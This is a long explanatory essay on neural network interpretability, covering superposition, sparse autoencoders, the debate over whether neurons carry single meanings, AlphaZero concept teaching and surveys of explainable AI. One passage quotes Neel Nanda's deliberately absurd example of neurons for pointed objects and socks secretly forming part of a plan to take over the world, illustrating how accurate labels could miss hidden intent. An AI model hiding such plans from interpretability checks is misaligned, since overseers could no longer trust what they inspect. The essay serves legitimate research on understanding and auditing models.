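Walid Saba, in Communications of the ACM, turns this into an argument against explainable AI. He is answering Browne and Swift's hope that researchers could work out what hidden units mean and use them in explanations. For example, a network might label a picture "building" because neuron 41435, which generally responds to hubcaps, had an activation of 0.32. At 0.87 the label would have been "car". Saba supposes that this neuron has two inputs and uses ReLU. Infinitely many combinations of inputs and weights then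 produce 0.87, so nobody can work backwards from the activation to the combination that produced it. He reasons that explanation requires meaning, that meaning requires a way to break a compound into its components, and that deep networks combine their components irreversibly. He therefore recommends that researchers "concede defeat".

### Reading patterns instead of units

Saba's calculation lets the weights vary, but training has already fixed them, and anyone who runs the network can record its inputs. If the weights are 0.5 and 0.3 and the inputs for a picture are 1.2 and 0.9, the inputs contribute 0.60 and 0.27 to a total of 0.87. Other combinations could have produced the same total, but the record shows which one did. MYCIN also relied on a record rather than working backwards from its conclusions. Several of its rules could support the same conclusion, and it could answer HOW questions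 only because its history tree recorded which ones had. A network's trace is an equally complete record, so if its entries lack meaning, irreversibility is not the reason. Saba also writes that a group of hidden units usually represents some salient feature, such as a cat's whiskers, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that no collection of neurons has a meaning anyone can capture.

Fodor and Pylyshyn give him less support than he supposes. They ask what kind of system the mind is, and they accept that subsymbolic states have a semantics, though a finer-grained one. They add that classical theories had long used features smaller than concepts, in fields from phonetics to vision, and they accept that a network can implement a system with a syntax. In *Systematicity redux*, McLaughlin presents their challenge to connectionists as a dilemma. A network theory that cannot explain systematic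 thought is inadequate, and one that explains it by implementing a language of thought (a system of mental symbols with a syntax) is no alternative to the classical view. The second outcome would still help someone trying to read a network, because there would be parts and arrangements to find.

A network can even have such structure without setting aside units for any part of it. In the scheme Hinton and colleagues describe, one group of units represents the agent of an action and another represents its object, so a reader at least knows which units to examine. Smolensky's tensor products, which he developed in other work, spread the roles over the units as well. Suppose John is the pattern (1, 2), Mary is the pattern (3, 1), and the roles of lover and loved are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). To put John in the role of lover, the method multiplies each of his numbers by each of the role's numbers,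 which gives four activations. It does the same for Mary in the role of loved, then adds the two sets of activations, position by position.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John as lover | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Mary as loved | 2.4 | −1.8 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| John loves Mary | 3.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

None of the four units stands for John, Mary or a role. But a reader who knows the pattern for "lover" can apply it to each pair of units: 3.0 × 0.6 − 1.0 × 0.8 = 1, and 2.0 × 0.6 + 1.0 × 0.8 = 2. The result, (1, 2), is the pattern for John. Applying the pattern for "loved" gives (3, 1), the pattern for Mary. "Mary loves John" produces different activations (2.6, 1.8, 2.2 and −0.4), and the same procedure correctly identifies Mary as the lover. A distributed code can therefore combine parts in a way that allows them to be recovered.

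The example works because the reader knows the role patterns and the patterns are at right angles to each other. A trained network comes with no list of its patterns, and it may not use this scheme. Researchers have to test experimentally whether its directions have readable meanings, for instance with probes, which are small classifiers used to detect a chosen property in the activations.

Another answer to the argument is to turn a trained network into rules. Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2024), in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*, agree that arrays of numbers are not symbolic. Under the definition they use, a symbolic language has symbols that can combine in infinitely many ways according to a grammar, and both the symbols and their combinations have meanings. Arrays usually have a fixed size, which rules out infinite combinations, and individual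 numbers in a distributed code mean almost nothing. Even so, their review covers 132 methods for extracting symbolic knowledge from trained models.

A reader can extract the rule "one or the other, and not both" from the first XOR network by hand, by replacing each hidden unit with the condition on the inputs that switches it on. In *Deriving equivalent symbol-based decision models from feedforward neural networks*, Seidel and Borghoff (2025) describe a similar but general procedure that traces activations and the inputs behind them from layer to layer and turns them into the branches of a decision tree. They built a prototype to show that the procedure is feasible.

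Extracted rules can still be unreadable. A layer of 50 ReLU units can have up to 2⁵⁰ combinations of units on and off, about a million billion, and an exact set of rules may need a separate case for each. A shorter list will disagree with the network on some inputs, which is the trade-off Søgaard describes. A rule's condition can also be obscure. A method applied to the three-unit hospital network in the previous section might extract a rule that raises the estimated risk whenever the weighted sum of admissions, blood sodium and distance from home is above 0.2. That rule has the form of a MYCIN rule, but a physician still cannot say what its condition means.

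### Concepts that people do not have

A direction in a hidden layer might correspond to a concept that nobody has. Mann and colleagues call this a form of foreign representation. It differs from Saba's worry because it would remain even if researchers could find every direction a network uses. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could learn such concepts from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind chess program that learned by playing against itself and plays better than any human.

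AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones it had considered, and looked for a direction v that separated them at every step t:

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of activations at step t of the preferred continuation, z⁻ₜ is the corresponding list for a worse continuation, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. v was meant to have as few nonzero entries as possible, so that it would capture one idea without irrelevant material.

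They first checked the approach on concepts chess players already have. For a set of standard strategic themes, the directions they found ranked new positions correctly 90 to 92% of the time, depending on the layer. When they strengthened one of these directions in the network, AlphaZero also solved more puzzles on that theme. This is evidence against Saba's conclusion, because people could state what the directions meant, and the directions affected the program's choice of move.

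To find new concepts, they used positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strength disagreed about the best move. They then discarded most of the directions that came out:

- *Teachability.* They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified a concept, and kept the concept only if this student did better on new examples. Students that trained on random positions improved much less. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
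- *Novelty.* They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its direction better from activations in AlphaZero's games than from activations in human games. This eliminated 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

Four grandmasters then took part, three rated between 2700 and 2800 and one between 2600 and 2700. They first solved puzzles that illustrated three or four of the concepts, four puzzles per concept. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

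| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles over all three phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 36 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 36 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 36 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 48 |

All four grandmasters improved, but the numbers are small. The fourth went from solving 6 of 16 puzzles to solving 7. All of them saw AlphaZero's continuations, so there is no way to tell how much they would have gained from practice alone, and the later puzzles may have been easier. The comparison with random positions addresses this problem only for the student networks.

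The grandmasters' comments show in more detail what they learned. In one position AlphaZero attacked a knight with its bishop to make Black push a pawn and weaken his own king's defences. It then retreated the bishop to its natural square. One grandmaster moved the bishop to that square at once, but after seeing the continuation called AlphaZero's idea "clever" and named the pawn move that it provoked. The same player solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four after it. The lessons failed to convey another concept, playing for space while behind in material. A grandmaster who had found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle missed AlphaZero's move in a later one.

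Provoking a pawn move is an old idea in chess, and Schut and colleagues write that the new concepts often combine familiar ones in ways that go against the usual principles. Their definition of superhuman knowledge includes new ways of reasoning with what people already know. The results therefore suggest that experts can learn unfamiliar combinations of familiar concepts. They are weaker evidence that experts can learn concepts with no human counterpart, and the teachability filter may have removed some of those before any grandmaster saw them.

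Chess is also a favourable case because strong programs can check whether a move is good. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises a book excerpt in which the physics researcher Mario Krenn expects computers to produce solutions that physicists cannot understand. The excerpt notes that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and that scientists have to explain their methods to their peers. Doctors similarly have to explain their decisions to patients. A doctor who had learned a network's concept from examples might predict its risk estimates quite well and still be unable to tell the patient what the concept was.

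## Whether single neurons carry single meanings

If every neuron had one fixed meaning, a person could interpret a layer using a list of neuron labels, without searching for meaningful directions. Researchers had some reason to hope for this because most networks apply their nonlinear function to each neuron separately. But early work on image networks found neurons that seemed to have several unrelated meanings. The best-known one, in the photograph classifier InceptionV1, responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, as Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* recounts. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues reported it in *Zoom In* (2020) and called such neurons polysemantic.

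A polysemantic neuron's label is a poor explanation for a decision. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, someone who sees only that it is active can't tell which of the two is in the picture.

### Five features in two neurons

For several years the leading explanation of polysemantic neurons was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting unrelated features share neurons. Astral Codex Ten illustrates it with two neurons that represent five concepts. A hospital network, for example, could use two neurons to represent five conditions by giving each condition its own direction, with the directions 72° apart so that they point to the corners of a regular pentagon.

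| Condition | Angle | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gout | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Asthma | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Shingles | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Migraine | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Anaemia | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Neuron 1 is positive for three unrelated conditions: gout, asthma and anaemia. To test for a condition, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in that condition's row and adds the products. For a patient who has only asthma, the asthma test gives 1. The tests for its neighbours, gout and shingles, give cos 72° = 0.31, and the other two give cos 144° = −0.81. ReLU units with a bias of −0.31 remove the 0.31 of interference, which leaves the asthma unit at 0.69 and all the others at 0.

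The scheme fails for some combinations of conditions. A patient with both gout and shingles produces the activations (0.19, 0.59), the sum of the two rows. The tests for gout and shingles then give only 0.19 each, which the bias cancels, while the asthma test gives 0.62. The network detects asthma, which the patient does not have, and misses both real conditions. Such errors are rare if the conditions are rare, because two or more coincide in only about 2.3% of patients when each affects 5% independently of the others. If each affected half of all patients, two or more would coincide in 81%, too often for the scheme to be useful.

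The conditions can be arranged around the pentagon in 12 orders (not counting rotations and mirror images), all of which work equally well. If trained networks store features this way, the features that share a neuron need not be related, and studying the neuron will not reveal a connection.

### Separating the features with a second network

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this sharing. It rewrites a list of activations, x, as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. In its standard form, training minimises the following quantity:

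‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ, where x̂ = Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length 1, and fᵢ is the amount of that feature, which cannot be negative. The first term penalises differences between the activations and their reconstruction, x̂. The second adds a penalty of λ for every unit of feature used.

The pentagon shows why the second term matters. The activations of the patient with asthma, (0.31, 0.95), equal 1 unit of asthma, but they also equal 1.62 units of gout plus 1.62 units of shingles. Both reconstructions are exact, so the first term is the same for both. The second term is smaller for asthma, because 1 is less than 3.24, so minimising it gives the correct description. But minimising it gives the wrong description of the patient with gout and shingles. The true description uses 2 units in total, and 0.62 units of asthma reproduce the same activations exactly with a smaller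 second term.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used a sparse autoencoder to extract many interpretable features from a small one-layer language model. One feature seemed to represent God. The model's own neurons were much harder to interpret. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on the interpretability rubric, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

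A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction differs slightly from the original activations. With λ = 0.1, the best amount of asthma for the first patient is 0.95 instead of 1, because the reduction in the second term outweighs the small error. To measure how much such errors matter, researchers substitute the reconstruction for the activations, run the rest of the network and check its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts. Suppose a language model has a loss of 3.0 normally, 4.0 when a layer's activations are all set to zero, and 3.2 with the reconstruction. The autoencoder has then preserved 80% of what the layer contributes. Nobody can use its features to explain the other 20%, which a rare but important decision might depend on.

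Enthusiasm for the method had faded by 2024 and 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*. Teams that mapped the same model got different features. Features that had seemed precise turned out to be vaguer on closer inspection. A feature like the "God" feature might activate on any awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to religion.

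Meanwhile, some researchers returned to studying neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a language model's neurons described its computations as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders did. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but imitate a layer's whole computation from input to output. Many of their learned features were copies of single neurons. The remaining features varied between training runs, but they included many additional concepts that people could interpret.

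### The cat-and-car neuron reconsidered

On 15 October 2026 Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, reversed his view of the neuron he had helped to make famous. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls a working hypothesis, he argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. After looking again at the pictures that activated the cat-and-car neuron, he concluded that it detects V-shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These cases support his reading, because a neuron that stored "cat" and "car" together for lack of space would not be expected to respond to a pool table.

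Cammarata also withdrew a second example from *Zoom In*, a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog-detecting neurons. He and Olah had thought the network stored the car feature there for later neurons to recover. He now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and that he knows of no published circuit that stores and recovers a feature this way.

He proposes *recursive generalization* as an alternative to superposition. On this account, a neuron starts with one pattern during training and then comes to detect related patterns, which lead to further ones in turn. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think that the letters and the phrase shared it by accident. Under recursive generalization, each new pattern develops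 from an earlier one, whereas superposition can combine arbitrary patterns. Researchers can look for this development by saving copies of the network during training.

Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. In the original network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He reports that 99 to 100% of them were when the network was retrained with later improvements in architecture but the same size and training data. If a shortage of neurons had made them hard to interpret, a network of the same size should have had the same problem. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, which split into neurons for particular cars in the larger ones.

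This doesn't rule out superposition in other networks, where a shortage of space may still matter. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model that allows only a few neurons per layer to be active at a time. Its neurons mostly have single meanings, and its designers used it to trace how compression produces polysemanticity.

A researcher may also find a single meaning only because they looked hard enough. In a passage quoted on the blog thezvi, Cammarata describes a neuron that fired mostly on "pr", but also on encoded web addresses and some Bengali. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the addresses and found "pr" words in them. The "pr" label is a real discovery about the neuron if it predicts which other addresses activate it. If it only fits the cases already seen, a determined observer could probably find a similar label for many mixtures.

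Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* quotes him as calling the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". The number of jobs assigned to the "do it yourself" neuron depends on the definition. By a strict count it has at least two, detecting a string of letters and detecting a phrase. Cammarata counts one main job with offshoots, and argues that why things share a neuron matters more than the count.

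### What the 90% figure counts

The essay's most quoted estimate comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Roughly 90% of *neuron poles* had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. In this type of model, a neuron multiplies two numbers, and the product can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Each pole can affect the output in its own way.

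The share of poles with one job can overstate the share of neurons with one job. If 90% of poles have one job, and a neuron's two poles are independent in this respect, then both poles have one job in only 81% of neurons. Even those neurons may have two unrelated jobs, one for each sign.

The figure also depends on which activations the auditors count. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds most strongly to text about the ship, but it also responds weakly to text about voyages in general and steam engines, which might count as further jobs. Cammarata says the share changes with the threshold for weak activations and with how finely one divides concepts, such as whether similar idioms in two languages are one thing. Imperfect tools can bias the count the other way by making related activations look unrelated. Some apparently unrelated activations of the *Titanic* neuron occurred where the next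 word was "boat", but the tool did not show this because it covered only the preceding text. He regards the 90% as a rough indication, and puts the share of "non-arbitrary mixtures" closer to 97% in small samples that he examined more closely, counting only strong activations.

In 2023, Cammarata's earlier project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure. As thezvi points out, the two figures, which seem to show a huge advance, do not measure the same thing. The 2023 project used much weaker tools on GPT-2 XL, an older model with 307,200 neurons, and counted neurons instead of poles.

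A new check of GPT-2 XL allows a fairer comparison because the model is the same. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, using modern AI tools, now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way. The rise from 1.7% must come from better tools, a looser criterion or both, but we can't tell from the two percentages how much each contributed.

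### Testing labels by prediction

A label is more convincing if it lets someone predict what a neuron will do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether labels do this in a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Goodfire released the results on 10 November as a technical companion to the essay. In this model, a *mixture of experts*, the neurons are divided into many groups called experts, and a component called the router picks a few groups for each token (a word or part of a word).

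Tigges and colleagues first checked how many activations the model needs. They set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero on each pass, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. In a model with a loss of 2.0, this would lower the probability of the correct next token by about 6% on average. Labels that cover only the strong activations could therefore capture most of what these neurons do, although an average can hide large errors in a few cases.

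Tigges and colleagues then traced which parts of the network drove each neuron and which parts used its output, and grouped the neuron's activations into "modes" according to these connections. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. This method partly addresses Nanda's concern about loose definitions, because it groups activations by what the network does with them and not only by whether a person sees a resemblance. Exceptions included a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes, and Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

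Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A separate model used each description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and it correctly told passages where the neuron fired from random text 95% of the time. This test is fairly easy, because random text seldom resembles what a neuron detects. Suppose a neuron fires in 100 of 10,000 passages, and the model is right 95% of the time both when the neuron fires and when it does not. The model would correctly pick out 95 passages but wrongly pick out another 495, so only 16% of its positive predictions would be right.

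In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues switched off a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then replaced its strong activations with values that a model had estimated from the description alone. This undid 73% of the reversible damage, so even a good label can leave something out. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which would be hard to do if the labels were plausible but wrong.

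### From a label to an understood network

The dispute mixes three claims that need different evidence: that people can label a neuron, that the label is complete, and that people understand the network. The tests by Tigges and colleagues are good evidence that people can label many neurons. They are weaker evidence that the labels are complete, because the labels mainly cover strong activations.

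Nanda accepts that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does, but his main worry is that they may not be able to guarantee a full picture. In his deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The label "pointed objects" would be accurate, but it wouldn't be enough to reveal the plan. On a smaller scale, in a neural network used by a hospital, a neuron for old age might lower the estimated risk only when a neuron for one particular ward was also active.

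Earlier evidence also suggests caution about explanations built from single neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons in AlexNet, an early image network, with principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. The most important components gave more complete explanations than the most important neurons, and people in a user study found them easier to interpret. Cammarata's results on architecture may mean that single neurons would explain newer networks better.

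Features can also be built from small groups of neurons that fire together, rather than from single neurons or directions found by a second network. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026), such features outperformed sparse autoencoders at steering language models. Some combinations of neurons recurred across features with related meanings, so the combination carried part of the meaning.

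In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that work together. One group, of six neurons in six layers, makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. When they switched this group off, the model's most likely next word after "Diagnostic services play an" changed from "essential" to "crucial". When they left the group on and switched off nearly all of the other 86,000 or so neurons in those layers, the predictions usually stayed almost the same.

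Switching off any one of the six neurons barely changed the predictions, because the others compensated. The label "promotes vowels after *an*" may fit each neuron, but no single neuron explains why the model followed the rule. Someone who tested the neurons one at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

Groups like this explain only a small part of what the model does. Shilov and colleagues found a group that explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Even on those prompts the explanation was partial. They caution that the search could have missed other groups, so 10.3% is not an upper limit. An AI model wrote the descriptions of the groups, and they warn that these may be inaccurate or too broad, citing Huang, Potts and colleagues (2023), who documented errors in generated explanations of neurons.

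Experiments that switch off groups of neurons can also mislead. In Cammarata's essay, Qwen3-32B answers "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. It answers "Simba" when a particular group of 18 neurons is removed, but removing 18 random neurons leaves the probability of "Scar" at 0.91. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, ran similar experiments on smaller models to find out what such a result establishes.

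Yavuz tested a small model on questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But the preference hardly changed when he replaced the selected neurons' activations with those from *other* capital questions. These activations were nearly the same for every question, so the neurons supplied something the model needed but, as far as he could tell, no knowledge specific to any one capital.

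His other experiment used questions like the riddle. He copied the activations of 12 neurons from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step, such as "Simba", and most answers shifted to that step. Copying all 12 was rarely necessary. On the *Lion King* question, 4 neurons were enough in one model, 8 in another and 7 in a third. For many questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the model's preferred answer. A group of neurons can therefore affect an answer without being the only possible explanation of it. Yavuz did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons and does not claim to refute that result.

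Understanding a whole network also depends on how many neurons a person would have to consider. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong on 28 November, reports how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token to prevent its loss from rising more than 2.9%. The group took that limit from the rise in loss in the companion paper. The result is preliminary, and the post, the group's first on the forum, had no comments yet.

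In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller *share* of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose about 20-fold.

| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
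| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The post also qualifies the companion paper's figure of about 7.8%, which is the share of neurons that Tigges and colleagues kept in the chosen experts. They left untouched a shared expert that runs on every token. Counting that expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the budget. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens into similar groups. inneratom-ai has not run that check on the model Goodfire used.

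These measurements do not test Cammarata's claim about labels, which inneratom-ai plans to study separately. Even if every neuron had a clear label, the opacity that Søgaard attributes to size would remain, because a person might still have to follow 286,000 labels for a single token. However, that count covers the neurons that keep the model's predictions accurate in general. Explaining one particular output may take far fewer, as the six neurons for "an" suggest.

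## What the surveys of explainable AI say and how they argue

Labelling neurons is one way to explain a network. By the late 2010s there were so many methods that researchers began writing surveys to sort them, and these surveys gave explainable AI much of its vocabulary and its usual justification. They give largely the same reasons why people need explanations of automated decisions, but they define explanation differently, and they found little research on whether explanations help the people who receive them.

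### How the surveys divided the field

Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, searched a publication database and found that interest in explaining AI models spread through the research community only from 2017. By then DARPA, the US military's research agency, had started a programme on explainable AI. The European Union had also adopted the GDPR, a data protection law that many researchers expected to give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions.

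Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, distinguished between methods that show what a model has learned and methods that explain single predictions, and demonstrated two of the second kind. They gave four reasons for wanting explanations: to check a system, to improve it, to learn from it and to comply with the law. Adadi and Berrada (2018) gave a similar list in *Peeking Inside the Black-Box*: to justify, control, improve and discover. They sorted methods by the complexity of the model, by whether a method explains the whole model or one prediction, and by whether it works on any model or only one type.

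Two surveys covered narrower areas. Holzinger and colleagues wrote about medicine, where a diagnosis may draw on images, written notes and molecular data such as gene sequences. They wanted doctors to be able to retrace any decision on demand, but did not ask for an explanation of every one. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) reviewed research on networks that process language. Many older language programs used features that a linguist could read, such as word classes, and much of the newer research looked for the same features inside networks. Other researchers visualized activations, wrote test sentences for particular points of grammar, or searched for inputs that fool a network. Belinkov and Glass found relatively little work on explaining single predictions.

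### One loan refusal, two classifications

The two most detailed schemes start from different questions. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, ask what problem a method solves, and recognise four:

- *model explanation*: finding a readable model that imitates the whole black box;
- *outcome explanation*: giving the reasons for one decision;
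- *inspection*: showing, in pictures or text, how the black box works or what makes some predictions more likely;
- *transparent box design*: building a readable model from the start.

In *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) consider mainly deep networks and group methods by what they explain about the network. Explanations of *processing* show why an input leads to an output, much as a trace of a program's steps would. Explanations of *representation* show what information the network contains. The third group, *explanation-producing* systems, consists of networks designed to be easier to explain.

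If a bank's network rejects a loan application, the bank might tell the applicant that her debts lowered her score by 0.30, two late payments lowered it by 0.15 and her income raised it by 0.10. At least two well-known methods could produce this list. LIME fits a simple formula to the network's outputs for slightly altered applications, while integrated gradients adds up the network's sensitivity to each input between a neutral starting point and the real application. The table classifies both versions of the list, along with four other things the bank might offer.

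| Explanation | Guidotti and colleagues | Gilpin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The list, from LIME | Outcome explanation | Processing |
| The list, from integrated gradients | Inspection | Processing |
| A decision tree that imitates the whole network | Model explanation | Processing |
| A hidden unit that responds to unstable employment | Inspection | Representation |
| A sentence that the network was trained to write | No matching type | Explanation-producing |
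| A short rule list used instead of the network | Transparent box design | Outside the scheme |

Guidotti and colleagues have a formal reason for separating two lists of methods that may be identical. They define an outcome explanation as one that comes from a readable model that imitates the black box near a particular case. LIME builds such a model, unlike integrated gradients. But they apply the definition inconsistently, because they also count Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of a picture that mattered to a network, even though it doesn't build such a model either.

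Gilpin and colleagues put the two lists in the same category, but they also put the decision tree there, which hides the difference between explaining one refusal and explaining the whole model. Their scheme is useful because an explanation's category suggests how to test it. Researchers can compare an imitating model's outputs with the original network's, and they can check whether a hidden unit detects the concept it is supposed to represent.

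Barredo Arrieta and colleagues covered about 400 works and separated models that people can understand directly from post hoc methods. They divided post hoc methods into six types: texts, visualisations, local explanations, examples, simplified models and scores for the relevance of each input. LIME fits three of these types, since it explains a single decision with a simplified model and reports relevance scores. The classification can still help someone find a method despite such overlaps, but counting the methods in each type would reveal little about the field.

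The surveys also define the same words differently. For Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, interpretability is a passive property of a model, and explainability covers what the model does to make its workings clear. Gilpin and colleagues call a description interpretable if people can understand it, and complete if it lets them predict the system's behaviour in many situations. They say an explainable model needs both. The bank's list would be interpretable by Gilpin and colleagues' definition even if the network behind it were not interpretable by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' definition.

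### The argument the surveys share

Despite these differences, the surveys justify the field in much the same way. Their argument can be set out in three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some automated decisions seriously affect people.
2. Those responsible for such decisions must be able to check and justify them.
3. Inspecting the internals of a neural network does not enable them to do so.
4. Therefore, they need methods for interpreting neural networks.

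To support the first premise, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues point to decisions in medicine, law and defence that "ultimately affect humans' lives". Guidotti and colleagues add the example of a program that St George's Hospital Medical School in London used in the 1970s and 1980s to screen applicants. The application data did not include ethnicity, but the program inferred it from surnames and places of birth, and it lowered the chances of women and ethnic minorities. They also cite a study of 500,000 credit records in which 29% of consumers had scores at least 50 points apart at three US credit agencies. Such a gap could cost a borrower tens of thousands of dollars over the life of a mortgage.

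These cases show how serious the decisions are, but they are weak evidence about neural networks. Guidotti and colleagues acknowledge that automated discrimination does not necessarily come from black-box models. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that FICO, a US credit scoring company, trained its models with logistic regression and gave interpretability as a reason. A logistic regression does the same calculation as one logistic unit in a network, weighting each input. If a borrower cannot find out why such a model gave her a low score, the cause may be secrecy, which disclosure could fix without any new method of interpretation.

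Samek and colleagues state the second premise for medicine, where "it would be irresponsible to trust predictions of a black box system by default". Their main example is a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia. It learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk, because those in the training data had received closer medical attention. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed care might have sent them home. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the error, since patients with asthma did die less often there. A doctor who saw the pattern would have recognised the error immediately.

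This example supports the claim that readable models can reveal some errors that accuracy scores miss, but not the broader premise that someone must be able to explain every decision. Samek and colleagues assert that an expert should be able to validate every far-reaching decision, but they give no evidence that experts who receive explanations catch more errors. Holzinger and colleagues concede that medical experts are sometimes unable or unwilling to explain their own decisions. If hospitals accept this from doctors, the surveys need to give a further reason to expect more from a network.

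The surveys have better grounds for the third premise, but they give different reasons for it. Samek and colleagues blame the "nested non-linear structure" of networks. Gilpin and colleagues emphasise the amount of computation, citing a popular image network that has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about 10 billion operations to classify one picture. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues mention the number of parameters and "sub-symbolism", a label they apply to ensembles of decision trees as well as to deep networks. None of these surveys includes a test like Søgaard's, which found that size alone could make a model opaque but nonlinearity alone could not.

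The case for explaining a network's decisions holds only if the network is worth using. A bank that cannot justify a network's refusals could use a short rule list instead. The surveys usually answer that the most accurate models are the least transparent. Holzinger and colleagues describe an inherent tension between accuracy and explainability, and give decision trees as an example of a clear but less accurate model. But their survey also includes a counterexample. It reports that a readable type of model, which Rich Caruana and colleagues applied to medical data, was about as accurate as the best unintelligible models.

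Even if people need methods of interpretation, as the argument concludes, it doesn't follow that any existing method meets the need. Much of the research also had other aims. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues found nine goals in the literature and listed the works that pursue each one. They list more than 100 works under informativeness, which mostly means extracting information about a model's inner relations, but only 14 under fairness, 9 under trustworthiness and 1 under privacy. Few of these works pursued the goals that most directly concern patients and borrowers, though the argument for explanations appeals to their needs.

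### Several meanings of interpretability

Lipton objected in 2016 that researchers were calling models interpretable without saying what they meant. He found that they wanted interpretability for different reasons: to trust a model, to discover causes, to know whether it would work in new conditions, to inform human decisions, or to make sure that it was fair. One property may not serve all these purposes. For example, if trust just means confidence that a model is accurate, good test results should be enough without interpretability.

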